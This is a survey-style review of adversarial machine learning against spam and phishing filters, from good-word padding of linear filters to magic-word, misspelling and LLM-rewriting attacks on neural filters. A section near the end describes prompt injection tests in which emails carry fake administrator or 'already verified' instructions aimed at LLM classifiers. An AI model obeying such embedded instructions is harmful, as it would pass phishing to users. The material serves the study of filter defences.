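The more common objection is that both sides know too much. The spammer knows the filter's weights, and the filter is built using the spammer's cost for each change and the value of a delivered message. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic, as did Jorgensen and colleagues. Dalvi and colleagues agreed that such knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. Their experiments gave both sides the correct numbers, so they don't show how good the guess has to be.

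Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The researchers proved that one exists if every possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the exact probability of every message, so they had the two sides take turns instead. Over repeated rounds with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers used the best words so heavily that the words became signs of spam. When spammers stopped using them, the words became good again.

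### Judging the parts of a message separately

Padding a spam with good words doesn't change how its pitch scores if the filter scores the pitch separately. Graham suggested a version of this approach in 2003. He thought filters might have to check whether the worst words in a message all occurred close together, or rescore the message using only its HTML.

Jorgensen and colleagues built such a filter using multiple instance learning, a method from drug research. A molecule can take several shapes, and it counts as active if any one of them binds to the target. In the same way, their filter splits a message into parts and calls the message spam if any part is spam. It computes a probability of spam p for each part by logistic regression, then multiplies the chances that the parts are legitimate:

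P(message is legitimate) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

In terms of odds, with o for the odds of each part, this becomes:

odds of spam = (1 + o₁) × (1 + o₂) × … × (1 + oₖ) − 1

The combined odds can never be lower than the odds of the most spam-like part. When "meeting attached thanks" is added to "refinance cheap click", the example filter gives the whole message odds of 1 and lets it through. Scored separately, the two parts have odds of 400 and 1/400, which the formula combines into 401. Adding more good words can bring this closer to 400 but not below it.

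The filter doesn't know which words the spammer added, so it needs a rule for splitting. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four:

- Split-half cuts the message in the middle, because spammers usually put the padding at the beginning or the end.
- Split-term sorts the words into bad, neutral and good groups according to how often they occur in spam and in legitimate mail.
- Split-projection treats the message as a point in space. It makes one part from the component that lies in the direction of a typical spam, and the other from the component in the direction of a typical legitimate message.
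- Split-subtraction makes one part by subtracting the average spam from the message, and the other by subtracting the average legitimate message.

The researchers divided 36,674 messages from a 2006 public collection into eleven batches by date. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. To attack the filters, they ranked words by their frequency in legitimate mail divided by their frequency in spam, took the top 1,000, and added up to 500 of these at random to half of the spam messages. The filters used only 500 features each, and only about a tenth of the added words were among them. The share of spam caught was as follows:

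| Filter | No padding | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so a filter that catches 50% of the spam is probably missing nearly all of the padded messages. If the filters kept catching unpadded spam as well as before, split-term caught about 89% of the padded messages and ordinary logistic regression about 15%. All these figures are for filters set to allow one in ten blocked messages to be legitimate, far more than most users would accept.

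Split-term was clearly the best under attack, but without an attack it missed 3.7% of spam, compared with 1.4% for ordinary logistic regression. Splitting also removes some of the protection that good words give to legitimate mail. Suppose a friend's note contains "cheap", "offer", "regards" and "meeting". The example filter gives it spam odds of 1/3. Splitting the note by type of word gives a bad part with odds of 10 and a good part with odds of 1/30. The combined odds are about 10.4, so the filter blocks the note.

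### Where splitting breaks down

Split-half depends on where the words are, which a spammer can exploit. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 good words through the pitch instead of putting them at the end, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. A long enough block at the end also works, because part of it falls in the same half as the pitch. The other three methods ignore word order, so scattering the padding makes no difference to them.

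The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter's training mail and features, and padded every spam with all the good words the filter used. Split-term caught 74.3% of the spam, but nearly a quarter of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Ordinary logistic regression caught only 5.7%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter in this test defeated for practical purposes.

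In another experiment, they removed the neutral and good words from the split-term filter, leaving only the bad ones. Padding then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of spam. Split-term caught almost the same share, 74.3%, under the full-knowledge attack, so that attack had probably cancelled whatever the filter was learning from the neutral and good words.

None of the four methods helps if the spammer disguises or replaces the bad words. Jorgensen and colleagues left this problem to other software that undoes disguises before filtering. Training on padded spam helped the other filters but slightly reduced the share of spam that split-term caught.

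They also tested a filter that uses compression instead of word counts. It compresses each message with two models, one built from spam and one from legitimate mail, and picks the class whose model compresses the message better. On unprocessed mail it resisted padding fairly well, but it read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the padding was at the end. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, it caught only 62.7% of the spam. A spammer could get the same effect by putting the padding first.

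### Giving no credit for good words

Removing good words is much safer if the filter is designed for it from the start. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a logistic regression filter in which no weight may be negative, which is usually done by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. The filter then passes a message unless the weights of its bad words add up to enough to block it. Good words still help to set the constant term during training, but they have no effect on the filter's decisions afterwards.

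Setting the four negative weights in the example filter to zero shows what this gains and loses. The threshold is still 9:

| Message | Odds with the original weights | Odds with good words at zero |
|---|---|---|
| refinance cheap click (spam) | 400 | 400 |
| refinance cheap click meeting attached (spam) | 4 | 400 |
| cheap offer (spam) | 10 | 10 |
| thanks meeting attached (legitimate) | 1/400 | 1 |
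| cheap offer regards meeting (legitimate) | 1/3 | 10 |

The padding no longer works, but the filter now blocks the friend's note in the last row. A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because the note has the same score as the spam that reads "cheap offer", and any threshold that lets one through lets both through. Real training would adjust the remaining weights, but it couldn't bring back evidence that the filter is no longer allowed to use.

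Fleshman and colleagues measured the loss on two public collections from 2006 and 2007, using the 10,000 most common words as features. They assumed that the attacker knew all the weights. Adding only seven words got every spam past the ordinary filter trained on the 2006 mail, and four words were enough for 2007. Added words got nothing past the non-negative filters. On mail that nobody had tampered with, the results were:

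| Collection and filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Blocked messages that were spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

If the test mail had the same mix of spam and legitimate messages as the full collections, the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. The ordinary 2007 filter blocked about 0.2%. A provider could raise the threshold to protect legitimate mail, but the filter would then miss even more spam.

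Fleshman and his co-authors focused mainly on detecting malware, and found that the lost accuracy was mostly missed malware rather than false alarms. They considered that acceptable. They also suggested running an ordinary classifier most of the time and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. Switching makes less sense for email, because a large provider receives padded spam all the time.

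They compared their 2006 result, 82.0% of spam caught, favourably with split-term's 74.3%. Both figures are for an attacker who knows everything. When 500 random good words were added to half of the spam, split-term caught 92.7%, and it also did better on ordinary mail. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different numbers of features and prepared the mail differently. Still, non-negative weights seem worth using mainly against a very well-informed attacker.

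### When adding a word removes a feature

Non-negative weights guarantee protection only if adding something to a message never takes a feature away. In the malware tests, this condition failed for MalConv, a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes. Attackers who appended harmless bytes could fool the ordinary version 95.4% of the time and the version with non-negative weights 0.6% of the time, instead of the expected zero. Malicious files tended to be short, so MalConv had learned to treat the filler after the end of a file as slightly suspicious, and the appended bytes replaced some of that filler.

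A mail filter can have the same problem. If it uses word sequences as features, an added word can break up a bad sequence. If it measures each word's share of the message, every added word reduces the share of the bad ones. A filter that only records whether single words are present avoids both problems.

Spammers can still remove or replace bad words. Fleshman and colleagues argued in 2018 that forcing them to do this is worthwhile because it takes more effort than adding words. That argument is weaker now that language models can rewrite a sales pitch automatically.

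### Spreading the evidence more evenly

A less drastic approach keeps the good words but prevents any of them from becoming too strong. As Lowd and Meek's maxent filter showed, a few very strong good words can make a filter easy to evade. Kołcz and Teo developed a method for keeping weights even during training. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the usual measure of evenness, for d weights sorted from the largest to the smallest without regard to sign:

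E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − the sum, for k from 1 to d, of the share of total weight held by the k largest)

E is 1 if all the weights are the same size and 0 if one word has all the weight. For the example filter, E is about 0.67 because "refinance" and "meeting" together have almost half the total weight.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the average minimum number of words a spammer would have to change. They had tested 200 linear classifiers, each trained on 200 messages. Even weights ought to force a spammer to change more words, but their explanation is that evenness takes no account of the messages. If every word in a filter has a weight of 1 or −1, E is 1, but a spam that scores 2 above the threshold needs only a couple of good words, while one that scores 30 above needs about 30. Evenness is not a reliable measure of security,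 though it might still be useful in larger filters, since the classifiers in this test had very little training data.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often limit a filter to a few hundred words because this saves computing time and barely affects accuracy on ordinary mail. It can make the filter easier to evade, since the spammer may need to change fewer words. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the features by a combined score:

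score of a feature set = accuracy + λ × average minimum number of changes needed to pass

Their program starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest score. For every candidate, it trains a new filter and attacks it to count the changes needed to get past it. This is slow, but the designer does it before the filter goes into use. The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for security. The researchers chose λ so that the filter would catch at most 1% less spam when nobody was attacking.

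If the example filter leaves out "meeting", the other three good words together lower the spam odds of "refinance cheap click" only from 400 to 13.3, so padding can't get the message through. But the filter also loses its best sign of legitimate mail, and the combined score accounts for both that loss and the added resistance to padding.

The tests used a support vector machine and 500 candidate words from the 2007 collection, with thresholds that blocked 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the new selection method was not significantly worse than the usual one. It did significantly better under every attack, including those by an attacker who had only a copy of the filter trained on 500 messages. But an attacker who knew which words the filter used and could change 20 of them evaded the filter almost every time.

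Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add items but not remove them. The program mostly selected features that were more common in malicious files. The result was close to Fleshman's design, although the program had no explicit instruction to ignore signs of legitimacy.

### Swapping one word for another

A small set of features also makes it easier for spammers to substitute words. Suppose the designer keeps "refinance" and drops "remortgage" because the two provide much the same information. The filter is just as accurate on ordinary mail, but a spammer can replace "refinance" with "remortgage", which the filter ignores. Counting changes makes this swap look harder than it is, because it counts as a removal and an addition even though the customer reads the same offer.

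In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik reported "severe shortcomings of feature reduction" against several kinds of attacker, especially those who could use synonyms or replace letters within words. In their 2018 paper, they tested letter replacement on the Enron mail against naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network. Errors rose sharply, and rose further as the limit on replaced letters went from two to three to four. This shows that a selection method can count the wrong thing if it treats every word as separate, though it doesn't directly refute Zhang's method, since the attacker in that experiment chose from a fixed list of words. Treating all the spellings of a word as one feature, as POPFile did with spaced-out letters, would remove some of these substitutes.

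Li and Vorobeychik's defence also corrects the main omission in Dalvi's game by choosing the filter's weights on the assumption that spammers will see them and respond as well as they can. Their exact method takes so much computation that it can handle only dozens of features.

A faster version first trains an ordinary filter. It then computes the best disguise for each spam message in the training data, adds the disguised messages to that data, and retrains the filter. It repeats these steps until the simulated spammers find no new disguises, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. By then the training data contains every disguise that these spammers would use against the final filter. The filter's total error on this data, measured by the quantity it was trained to minimise, is therefore an upper limit on its error under the same attack.

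This version can handle thousands of features. The guarantee covers only the training messages and the simulated spammers, so real spammers may find disguises that the program missed. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the filter still performed fairly well when attackers behaved differently from the simulated spammers.

### Signals that are harder to fake

All of these designs still judge a message by its words, which a spammer can easily change. Graham expected links to decide the contest between spammers and filters instead. About 95% of the spam he received contained a web address, because the seller needs some way for customers to respond, and that link has to work however much the spammer rewrites the text.

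Graham proposed that users share a list of sites advertised in spam, so that a filter could treat any address on it as a very bad word. A list of this kind protected SpamAssassin from most of Karlberger and colleagues' synonym attack. Graham also suggested that a filter could fetch the linked page and score the text there. Richard Jowsey said this worked well in his filter death2spam, which already did it in borderline cases. Finally, Graham wanted filters to wait to score messages until the user checked for mail, since by then thousands of other people would probably have seen the same spam.

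Spammers control only part of a message's header. They can write anything in the "From" line, but the receiving server records the network address of the computer that connected to it and can look up that address on a blacklist. The Cutwail spammers lost many of their messages this way. Headers also help explain why some of Lowd and Meek's attacks failed when they changed only the words in the body.

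Authentication makes a sender's reputation more reliable. The owner of a domain can publish a list of servers that may send its mail, or a key that receivers use to check a digital signature on each message. A spammer then can't easily exploit a bank's good reputation. Authentication doesn't show that anyone wants the mail, since spammers can register their own domains and sign their messages correctly. But a new domain has no history of legitimate mail, and the spammer has to replace it when its reputation goes bad. Otherwise, the spammer has to break into an account at a trusted domain.

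These signals help only if words can't cancel them. Suppose the example filter multiplies the odds by 1,000 when a message contains a known spam link. "Refinance cheap click" with such a link has odds of 400,000, and adding all four good words lowers them only to about 670. A real filter may know thousands of good words, and enough of them could outweigh the link. The designer can prevent this by limiting how far words may lower the score, or by blocking any message with a listed link, regardless of its other words. The designer needs similar caution with links that lower the score, since spammers also add links to innocent websites.

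A filter that ignores good words can also block legitimate mail. An honest sender who shares a server with a spammer may end up on a blacklist, and the ordinary words in the sender's message will not help.

The table compares each design with an ordinary filter. The figures come from different collections and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the designs against one another.

| Design | Tested by | Result under attack | Cost on ordinary mail | What still gets through |
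|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the cheapest disguise | Dalvi and colleagues | Missed 93 of 481 padded spams, while naive Bayes missed all 481 | Blocked no legitimate mail in that test, but the formula lets through some undisguised spam | Spam with no padding or with more than it needs |
| Splitting by type of word | Jorgensen and colleagues | Caught 92.7% of spam with half of it padded, against 56.7% without splitting | Missed 3.7% of spam instead of 1.4% | Spam with disguised or replaced bad words |
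| Non-negative weights | Fleshman and colleagues | Stopped every attack that only added words | Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% and from 99.7% to 93.6% | Spam with disguised or replaced bad words |
| Even weights | Zhang and colleagues | Evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed | Not measured | Spam with enough good words |
| Feature selection that counts the attacker's effort | Zhang and colleagues | Spammers needed more changes, but 20 were nearly always enough | No significant loss | Spam with substitutes for the chosen words |
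| Links, headers and sender reputation | Lowd and Meek, for headers and other features | Word changes in the body alone failed in 16.3% to 27.6% of runs | Blacklists can catch honest senders | Spam from new domains or hijacked accounts |

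## Word attacks on neural networks and language models used as filters

Good words work against a linear filter because each one has a fixed negative weight, whatever else the message contains. In most neural networks, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so "meeting" might help one spam message get through and do nothing for another. In tests published in 2025, added words still got spam past neural filters, although the most striking results have a simpler explanation than the one the researchers gave. Disguising the words of the pitch worked better. Language models that follow written instructions can also be misled by instructions in the spam itself, a weakness that no word-counting filter had.

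### How a neural filter scores a message

A neural filter turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The filter then combines the vectors and uses them to compute a spam score.

The simplest way to combine them is to take the average. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, did this with vectors of 100 numbers each. One of their filters applied logistic regression to the average, which makes it a linear filter after all. If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the n words and w holds the filter's weights, then

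score = b + w · (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = b + (w·v₁ + … + w·vₙ)/n

Each word contributes a fixed amount, w·v, regardless of its neighbours. Dividing the sum by the number of words, n, even helps the spammer. If three words contribute 2 each, their average is 2, and adding three words that contribute nothing lowers it to 1.

Other networks take context into account. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the words in order and updates a running summary after each one. A transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT, uses attention. For each word, it computes a relevance score s for every word in the message, then mixes their vectors in these proportions:

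share of word j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

After several rounds of mixing, "free" in "free on Tuesday" has a different vector from "free" in "free prize". The last step is usually still a weighted sum, but it adds up features of the whole message instead of single words.

Padding can still matter, because the attention shares always add up to 100%. In a network with a single round of attention, a bad word with a relevance score of 3 gets 67% of the attention if the message has ten other words that score 0. With 100 such words, it gets only 17%. Training can teach the network to give bad words higher scores, so padding isn't guaranteed to work.

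### Translating features back into words

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change every pixel slightly. Words don't allow this, and a small change in a filter's features may not correspond to any possible email. The "magic word" studies found a way around the problem. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and Cheng and colleagues tested it more widely in 2022. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, explain how it works:

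1. The attacker trains a substitute filter, a support vector machine, on labelled mail. Its features are word counts, scaled down for words that occur in many messages.
2. A program takes some spam messages and changes their features in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the spam score fastest. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the program pulls it back.
3. When the verdict changes to "legitimate", the program lists the words whose features changed most.
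4. It keeps only the words that occur in legitimate mail and never in spam. These are the magic words.

The last step makes the result usable in a real email. A word that never occurs in spam has a feature value of zero in the original message, so that value can only have increased, and the attacker can reproduce the increase by adding the word.

Magic words are good words found by a different method. If the substitute filter is linear, the direction in step 2 depends only on its weights, so the search is largely a matter of looking up the strongest good words. Words found on one filter reportedly also work on others. Cheng and colleagues tried them on decision trees, logistic regression, a neural network and a combination of all three, and according to Tang and Li the attack worked in every case.

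### Magic words against GPT-2 and BERT

Tang and Li tried the same kind of attack on two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They added a final layer to each to classify messages as spam or legitimate, then trained it on one of two public collections. The first contained 33,092 Enron emails, about half of them spam. The second was the linguistics mailing-list collection that several earlier studies had used. After two passes through the training data, the filters missed between 0.9% and 3.3% of unaltered spam.

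The attacker in this test knew nothing about the language models and sent them no queries, but had the large advantage of labelled mail from the same collection. The 11 magic words for Enron included the names of employees and company systems, and many of the 23 words for the mailing list were linguistics terms. Graham had expected that spammers could not find such words.

The researchers suspected that a language model would be less easily fooled by a string of unconnected words, so they also worked the magic words into sentences. They inserted the words or sentences at different points in each spam. This table gives the share of Enron spam that the filters missed after two passes of training:

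| Where the text was added | GPT-2, words | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, words | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| At the beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| At the end | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

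Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. This explanation doesn't fit BERT well, because BERT uses the text on both sides of each word.

A more likely explanation is that the filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message. A token is a word or part of a word, and unusual names often take several. A dozen such names at the beginning could use up most or all of the 32 tokens, so the filter would classify the message without processing the sales pitch. Text added at the end would usually fall outside the limit and have no effect. Jorgensen and colleagues' compression filter had a similar limitation.

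The middle rows of the table are better evidence that magic words affect these models, because the filter usually processed at least some of the pitch. Even in those rows, the added text may have pushed the rest of the pitch past the limit. The experiment therefore does not show how well magic words would work against a filter that processes whole messages.

Coherent sentences worked better than loose words when inserted after the first sentence of the spam, but not consistently when inserted elsewhere. Even a modest advantage matters because Graham proposed in 2003 to detect padding by checking whether the text seemed grammatical, and magic words in a well-formed sentence would pass that check.

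Another of Tang and Li's experiments helps explain why words from a particular organisation are so effective in attacks. They trained filters on one collection of mail and tested them on another. They call this a poisoning attack, although nobody tampered with the training data. After two training passes over the linguistics mail, BERT missed 19% of the spam in the Enron collection and blocked 40% of the legitimate mail. It had apparently learned the topics linguists write about more than the features that distinguish legitimate mail in general.

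### Words, characters and sentences compared

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) compares several attacks on six neural filters. The filters were a plain network, a convolutional network (which detects short patterns of neighbouring words), an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a transformer trained only on the spam data, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT already trained on general text. The researchers used three public collections, and the results below are for about 6,700 test messages from the Enron collection.

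The attacker could see the LSTM filter's numerical scores. By submitting each word as a message of its own, the attacker got a spam weight for every word with one query per word. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who saw only verdicts, needed far more queries to rank words by strength. The researchers then chose words making up 3% of the collection and deleted them, replaced them with a symbol for an unknown word, or substituted synonyms. In the character attacks, they altered 30% of the letters in the chosen words. The attacks also ran in reverse on legitimate mail, so the accuracy figures cover both kinds of error:

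| Filter | No attack | Synonyms | Words deleted | Words made unknown | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.4% | 96.8% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| LSTM | 98.6% | 96.3% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 97.4% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 96.6% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
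| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% |

About half of the test messages were spam, so a filter with 55% accuracy misclassified nearly all the messages of one kind. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, the filters mostly let spam through. The LSTM's accuracy fell sharply because the attacker had used the LSTM's scores to choose the words, but the same words also made the other five filters less accurate.

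The researchers also tried two ways of using context to choose words. One replaced each word in a message with the unknown symbol and measured how the LSTM's output changed. The other used the weights from an attention layer. Both did less damage than scoring words in isolation. For example, deleting words scored in isolation lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting words chosen by the other two methods lowered it only to 96.7% and 96.1%. The ranking was the same for word deletion on all six filters. The methods may have changed different numbers of words per message, but the result suggests that these filters still relied heavily on individual bad words, much as a linear filter does.

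Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms. Karlberger and colleagues had run into the same problem with brand names.

Misspellings worked much better here than they had against Graham's filter, which soon learned each new spelling as a sign of spam. The test may explain most of the difference. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained their filters once and never showed them the misspelled messages, so every misspelling was new to the filters. The misspellings were also heavy, with three stray letters added to a nine-letter word, which might put off customers as well as confuse the filter. The researchers had also removed all links and numbers from the messages, and these are harder for a spammer to change.

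The attack most like a good-word attack added one legitimate sentence to each spam message. Accuracy fell to 98.4% for the LSTM, 96.3% for the transformer and 91.2% for the plain network. Some of the published rows for the other three filters appear to be swapped or repeated. The effect is small, but the attack added only one sentence. Even the best passive word list in Lowd and Meek's study needed more than 100 words to get half of the blocked spam past a linear filter.

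### Correcting the spelling first

A filter could reduce the damage from misspellings by correcting them before scoring the message. Kulal and colleagues tested this on phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Their program corrected spelling and split words that the sender had run together, then passed the text to one of five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

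They attacked 498 phishing emails with published programs that find the most influential words in a message and misspell them until the verdict changes. A program called DeepWordBug got 423 of the 438 emails that the basic logistic regression filter had caught past it, using about 76 queries per email. The researchers then cleaned the successful emails and ran them through the filters again. This table shows how many of them the filters now caught:

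| Filter and attack program | Basic cleaning only | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, DeepWordBug | 15.8% | 94.2% |
| Neural network, DeepWordBug | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Logistic regression, TextBugger | 35.9% | 55.9% |
| Neural network, TextBugger | 41.5% | 63.0% |

Correction helped less against TextBugger, perhaps because that program altered more of each message. In its successful attacks on the logistic regression filter trained on corrected text, it changed an average of 57% of the words, compared with 22% for DeepWordBug.

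These results are probably too favourable to the defence, because the researchers corrected the spelling only after each attack had ended. In a real filter, the correction would be part of the system the attacker tests, so the attack program could keep looking for misspellings that survive it. Training on corrected text did not make the classifiers themselves more robust. DeepWordBug succeeded in 69% of its attempts on the original neural network, but in 95% on the one trained on corrected text.

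Correction also made the neural network block more legitimate messages in ordinary mail. On later emails that the researchers had held back, the network caught 93.1% of phishing instead of 90.1%, but the share of legitimate messages it blocked, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%, possibly because the corrector changes unusual names into ordinary words, removing evidence that a message is legitimate. It also removes misspellings that are evidence of spam.

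Another option is to train the filter on altered messages. Kulal and colleagues did not test this, but they report that it raised the F1 score of a BERT phishing filter from 86.2% to 91.7% in a 2023 study by Mehdi Gholampour and Verma. F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of blocked messages that are phishing. As with Lowd and Meek's retraining, such a gain applies to the kinds of changes in the training data, and an attacker may switch to others.

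### When a language model writes the spam

In 2003, Graham argued that a filter made spammers' work much harder if it forced them to write cleverly. A few skilled programmers wrote the software for sending spam, but many less skilled people wrote the messages, and Graham said that rewriting a pitch automatically "would take AI". Language models undo the filter's advantage, because a programmer can now build the rewriting into the software.

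Tests of whether rewritten spam gets past filters have had mixed results so far. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, then ran them through their six filters. DistilBERT classified 71% of the emails correctly, while the other five filters scored between 32% and 46%, which is worse than guessing.

It isn't clear which mistakes the filters made. Five of them classified only 6% to 8% of the emails in one of the two groups correctly, and Hotoğlu and colleagues took that group to be the spam. But in their sentence tests, the counts in the same columns fell when they added spam sentences to legitimate mail. This suggests that the group was the legitimate mail and the five filters were blocking nearly all of it. They were trained on legitimate mail from Enron's employees, and GPT-3.5's polite messages about team events and project meetings may have been too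 different from it. If so, DistilBERT passed 98% of the legitimate emails but missed 56% of the spam.

Kulal and colleagues had more success in catching machine-written phishing. They generated about 300 emails with ChatGPT and Llama 3, then kept the 88 that looked like convincing phishing. Before they added spelling correction, the filters that used averaged word vectors caught 93% to 100% of these, compared with 81% to 91% of the phishing written by people in the later emails. With spelling correction, four of the five filters caught fewer of the machine-written emails, which contained few misspellings.

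The test has the same weakness as Hotoğlu's. All of Kulal's legitimate mail came from Enron between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails were from 2005 or later. A filter could do well by blocking anything that didn't resemble old Enron mail, and the researchers did not check whether it would also block legitimate emails written by a language model.

Neither study quite tested Graham's idea. His spammer would ask a model for a pitch that avoids the usual signs of spam, but the researchers asked for recognisable spam that made offers too good to be true or impersonated well-known brands.

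*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails in professional language while keeping the meaning and every request. They then asked three language models to label the 189 usable rewrites as phishing or safe. GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 missed none. The researchers started with emails that all three models had caught, so the number of misses could only stay at zero or rise, and a few misses may be due to chance.

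Grok-3, which missed none of the rewritten phishing, also blocked the most legitimate mail. In another test, with 170 legitimate emails in English, it blocked 24.1%, while GPT-4o blocked 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 4, which had missed the most rewritten phishing, blocked 2.4%. A threshold creates the same trade-off in a linear filter. Wording affected legitimate mail too. Translating the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi raised the share of legitimate messages that Claude Sonnet 4 blocked to an average of 24.1%.

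None of these tests gave the language model feedback. A spammer could have the model revise a message until the filter let it through, as Cutwail's customers did by hand with SpamAssassin. The results therefore measure a passive attack and provide little evidence about an active one.

### Instructions inside the message

In Hasan's study, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 written instructions for classifying an email, followed by the email itself, rather than training them on labelled spam like the earlier filters. The instructions and the email both reach the model as text, so a sender can use an attack called prompt injection, which means writing something in the email that resembles an instruction from the operator.

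An injected instruction is meant to change the filter's task, for example by telling the model to label everything as safe, whereas good words leave the task unchanged and add evidence that offsets the pitch. A naive Bayes filter can't follow the instruction and only counts the weights of its words. The GPT-2 and BERT filters couldn't follow it either, because they had been trained only to classify messages, although its words could still affect their scores.

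Hasan and colleagues wrote six short texts of this kind. Some gave the model a new task or claimed to come from its administrator, while others asserted that somebody had already verified the email. Adding each text to each of the 189 rewritten phishing emails produced 1,134 test cases. The second column shows how many the models would have missed if the added texts had made no difference:

| Model | Expected misses without instructions, of 1,134 | Actual misses with instructions, of 1,134 |
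|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 13 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 144 | 33 (2.9%) |
| Grok-3 | 0 | 18 (1.6%) |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 caught more of the phishing when it contained an instruction. The instruction acted like a very bad word, probably because ordinary emails don't contain instructions on how to classify them. Grok-3, the third model, did worse but still caught more than 98%.

In a second test, Hasan and colleagues added one of the six texts to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording. Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. They treat these figures as the attack's success rates, but don't report how many of the same emails each model missed without the added text. Grok-3 had misclassified 12% of the balanced set the emails came from, so it might have missed many of them anyway. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of 10% to 40% for its attacks,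 but the highest evasion rate in its results is 12.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4 on rewritten emails.

Prompt injection was therefore a real but small weakness in these tests. The six texts were blunt, and the researchers did not adjust them to see what would work. An attacker with an account on the same mail service could try many versions and keep those that got through, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did with words. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

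## What spam filtering taught about machine learning under attack

People who build malware detectors, image classifiers and language models now face problems that first appeared in spam filtering. The spam experiments support five general lessons about learning systems under attack. Later work has confirmed some and narrowed others.

### A classifier changes the data it will later see

Most learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption and treats coping without it as the central problem of learning under attack. Methods for drifting data relax the assumption, for example by giving recent messages more weight. But as Dalvi and colleagues pointed out, these methods allow the data to change over time, not in response to the classifier.

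Barreno and colleagues describe the dependence as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The defender chooses a learning method, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A, for altering data.
3. The defender trains on a set of messages X, which produces the filter f = H(X).
4. New messages arrive from A(X, f), so they depend on the filter itself.

The last step makes a common way of choosing between filters unreliable. Suppose a provider has used filter A for a year and tests a new filter, B, on last month's spam. B catches more of it, but spammers wrote that spam to get past A, and nobody has tried to get past B yet. They will start trying once the provider switches, and the provider can't tell from last month's mail how well they will do.

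Image spam is a good example of data changing in response to filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that spammers began putting their text inside pictures in 2005 to avoid filters that analysed words. Filter makers responded by recognising known pictures and extracting the text from new ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. The noise is stronger evidence that spammers were reacting to filters than the rise and fall of tricks in the SpamAssassin data, because it makes an advertisement harder to read and is useful only against software.

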